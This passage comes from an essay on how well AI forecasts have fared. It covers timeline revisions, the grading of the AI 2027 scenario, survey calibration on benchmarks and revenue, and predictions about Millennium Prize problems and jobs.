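Some of the delay in 2025 was therefore to be expected, since another year was passing without AGI. But that can't account for most of the delay, because Kokotajlo's TED-AI median moved two and a half years in only nine months. The earlier dates of 2026 are harder to explain this way, because uneventful time pushes medians later. In April, August and November, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier, which is weak evidence that they underreacted the first time. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

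Forecasters who overreacted would show a different pattern, moving their dates a long way and then partly back. Tadepalli suspects something like this and calls the reactions to METR's report "suspiciously asymmetric". A forecaster who moves a long way on news of acceleration at one company should also be ready to move back if similar studies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind find much less.

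## How earlier forecasts have fared

It is too early to judge forecasts of full cognitive automation by 2030, but the deadlines of some much older forecasts have passed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Marvin Minsky, another founder, said in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists both, along with the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast of humanlike computers by around 2010. Moravec extended an exponential trend in computing to get his date, as many forecasters still do.

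Today's forecasters have also made smaller predictions about test scores, revenue and jobs, and many of those can now be checked. Most people predicted lower test scores than AI systems achieved.

### Eighteen months of underestimates

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts by AI experts, superforecasters, the public, company leaders and himself with what happened. Many of the numbers come from the LEAP panel, which he joined in August 2025. He checked each forecast against the outcome without using a formal scoring rule. For his own forecasts, he checked whether the outcome fell inside the range he had given.

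| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
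| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two rows were higher than most people's, so the typical panelist missed by even more. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to eighteen months.

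The time-horizon forecasts went out of date unusually fast. When LEAP's spring survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed.

Todd blames his early misses partly on how he read low scores. If a model's score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, a forecaster who adds two points every half-year expects 10% eighteen months later, while one who expects the score to keep doubling expects 32%. He also couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster progress continued.

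Forecasters had underestimated AI progress before. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, with 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and by mid-2025 it could score 38 of the questions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. But on AI both groups expected too little progress, and superforecasters were further off, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models scored much higher than either group had expected on three benchmarks, including one of competition mathematics.

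### AI 2027 against the calendar

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the numerical predictions in *AI 2027*, which they helped write. They gave each prediction a pace, where 100% means that events kept up with the scenario and 50% means that they moved half as fast. The average was 58% to 66%, depending on how they averaged across categories, and they rounded it to about 65%. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo consider that a worse measure.

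At 65% of the scenario's pace, each of its months takes about a month and a half. The scenario starts in April 2025 and goes from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months later. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, which moves this period to between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

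AI 2027's worst benchmark miss was on the coding test SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 percentage points instead of 13. The time horizon advanced at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the forecast's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the published graph, which was mistaken.

AI's help with research was also behind the forecast. AI Futures Project had written the scenario before METR's trial in which AI slowed programmers down, and afterwards lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start. In a comment under the post, it explained that this help had grown a lot during 2025, but only to about the level it had originally assumed for the beginning of the year. It thought the grade was arguably too harsh.

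By August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. Part of the improvement may come from a change in the questions. Lifland and colleagues had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one they had done badly on, but also the late-2025 predictions about computing power, most of which had been on pace, so the net effect is unclear.

They were most wrong about public opinion. They had expected AI to become much more prominent among people's concerns, but the survey they used showed no change, though they suspect it was a poor measure. In the scenario, by mid-2026 the Chinese government has also merged the country's AI projects and given priority to acquiring chips, and the leading American company can protect itself against criminal syndicates and disgruntled staff. Neither had happened. Their estimate that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind was close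 to the four months that Epoch AI's index implied.

*AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It forecast that the largest AI company would be earning an annualised $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd. He considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Its writers published a spreadsheet that lets others check their grades, but they chose the measures and how to average them.

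### Same score, different dates

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI, the AI Digest and AI Futures Project reviewed the 421 sets of answers together. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than published researchers do, probably because most found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X.

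| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
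| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The last column shows how often respondents' 80% ranges contained the result. If respondents judged their uncertainty well, about four in five ranges should contain it. Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% did, though only about a third of respondents gave ranges. The revenue ranges were much too narrow. They missed partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure, but also because the three companies' revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year, when many respondents had assumed it would double or triple.

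The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that OpenAI announced o3's score of 24% while the survey was open, and that this already exceeded the median that earlier respondents had predicted for a year later. People who answered after the announcement predicted slightly too high a score. The overall median of 40% matched the result because it combined the two groups.

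Even so, these respondents did much better than the LEAP panel. In August 2025 Todd forecast 32% for the end of *2026*, and most of the panel's forecasts were lower. Whether forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics depends a good deal on which ones were asked.

Epoch AI found no detectable difference in accuracy on the benchmark questions between people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later. The first group had a mean score of −0.014 and the second had +0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 39% of the time.

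A year's results can support one long-run view over another only if the two views predicted different results for that year. For example, two people might both expect Epoch AI's index to rise 15 points a year, but one thinks full cognitive automation needs 45 more points and the other thinks it needs 225. Their dates for full automation are three and fifteen years away, but their yearly forecasts will be equally accurate until the first date arrives.

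According to Epoch AI, Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree in roughly this way. Erdil forecasts a later date largely because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to real work, so a year of rising scores doesn't count against his forecast. The survey was somewhat more informative than the example, because people with earlier dates did tend to forecast higher scores, and a year of unusually fast or slow progress could have favored one group over the other. But it covered only one year, and scores on its five benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, so they amount to fewer than five separate tests.

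### The mathematics miss

In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than a thousand published AI researchers when AI would solve a famous unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054, roughly 29 years away. In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

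LEAP's experts were closer, but not by much. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040 or substantially help to, as Murphy and colleagues report. Sarma and colleagues add that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. If each of them had spread that chance evenly over the fifteen years, they would have given these odds for the first year:

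| Chance by 2040 | Implied chance in any one year |
|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3% |
| 60% | 5.9% |
| 81% | 10.5% |

So the solution surprised even the optimists. It was about four and a half times as likely on their view as on the pessimists', which is a good reason to give their forecasts more weight. But one early success doesn't prove they understood why it would happen. The hundreds of other solutions are harder to explain as luck.

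The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035. Only 17 people took part. The question requires the AI to work independently and the proof to be published in a peer-reviewed journal, so the forecast includes time for mathematicians to review the proof.

Todd had given the event a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems that have known answers, as FrontierMath's do, and finding something new. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". One AI commentator was too optimistic, giving a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, and missed by about nine months.

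The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium problems. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he complains that people now respond to each such event by choosing a harder one to wait for. His complaint is fair when applied to anyone who named mathematics as the test and then changed it.

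This doesn't mean that office work is also 27 years ahead of schedule. In AI Impacts' 2023 round, researchers gave HLMI an even chance by 2047, several years before the date they later gave for the famous problem. Mathematics came first instead. AI can now solve problems that mathematicians had long failed to solve, while no model meets Epoch AI's standard for its own staff. The researchers overestimated how long mathematics would take, so their other dates may be too late as well. But they also misjudged what is hard for AI, which makes it difficult to tell which dates those are.

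### Predictions that came too early

The blogger jessicata collects predictions about AI every year and grades the ones that have come due. Most of the predictions for 2025 overestimated AI. Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year. An anonymous poster predicted that the AI agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Another expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test on which the best model got 37%.

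The most disputed prediction is Dario Amodei's claim in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. jessicata marks this as false "in the relevant sense" and rejects lines of code as a measure, since a trivial script can produce any number of them. One reader replied that lines are a natural way to measure an amount of code, but thought Amodei was probably wrong anyway.

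AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. Two of the four misses were by Amodei and Musk, and a third was Sam Altman's expectation that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The oldest was by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do the work better within about five years.

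One success in five sounds much worse than Todd's verdict that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, partly because the two measure different things. A ledger counts a prediction that comes true nine months late as a failure, the same as one that never comes true, while Todd asks how late it was. His question is more useful for judging a forecast of 2030, but his rule of thumb only covers predictions about the near future. It doesn't apply to Hinton's five-year prediction, which was still wrong long after the deadline.

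One prediction of full cognitive automation is about to come due. In 2025 the entrepreneur Emad Mostaque said that by the following year AI would probably do any job that can be done remotely on a computer better, faster and more cheaply than a person. Judging by AI's results on paid and office work, he will be wrong.

### Output, jobs and the choice of questions

Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while", and most other forecasters agreed. So far they have been right, since economists have found only small effects of AI on output and employment. An earlier study published by Open Philanthropy found a similar split in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of AI publications. They also overestimated economic measures, though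 to a lesser extent.

Revenue is a mixed case. It is a real-world result, and it grew faster than almost anyone expected. But $100 billion a year is about 0.3% of American GDP, even if every customer were American. AI companies can beat every revenue forecast for another year or two without changing national output much.

Correctly predicting small effects is also weak evidence that a forecaster understands AI, because nearly everyone predicted them. People who expect full automation in 2028 and people who expect it in 2060 could all have forecast an ordinary 2026. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) will allow a better test. It recorded what economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public expect AI to do to the American economy, so it will be possible to check which group was closest.

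How accurate past forecasts look depends heavily on which questions are checked. In Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander checked 32 milestones from AI Impacts' 2016 survey and concluded that researchers had got the pace of progress "just right". The journalist Kelsey Piper and a co-author looked at language models in 2022 and 2023 and found that researchers, superforecasters and most others had been surprised. Both findings can be true, because the 2016 milestones also included folding laundry and playing Angry Birds, where AI was slower than the researchers had expected, and misses like these could offset the surprises in language.

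Questions about benchmarks have their own bias toward the abilities that are about to improve fastest, because researchers usually build a benchmark when models have just begun to do a kind of task, and companies then train their models to do well on it. Collections of famous predictions have the opposite bias. jessicata points out that people who make striking claims about next year tend to expect a lot from AI, and an archive limited to incorrect and unsettled predictions leaves out the ones that came true.

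Few forecasts so far would test whether an AI could do the furniture wholesaler's accounts. Dwarkesh Patel made one in 2025, giving a median of 2028 for an AI that can do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week. That includes finding receipts on different websites and emailing people who haven't sent their invoices.
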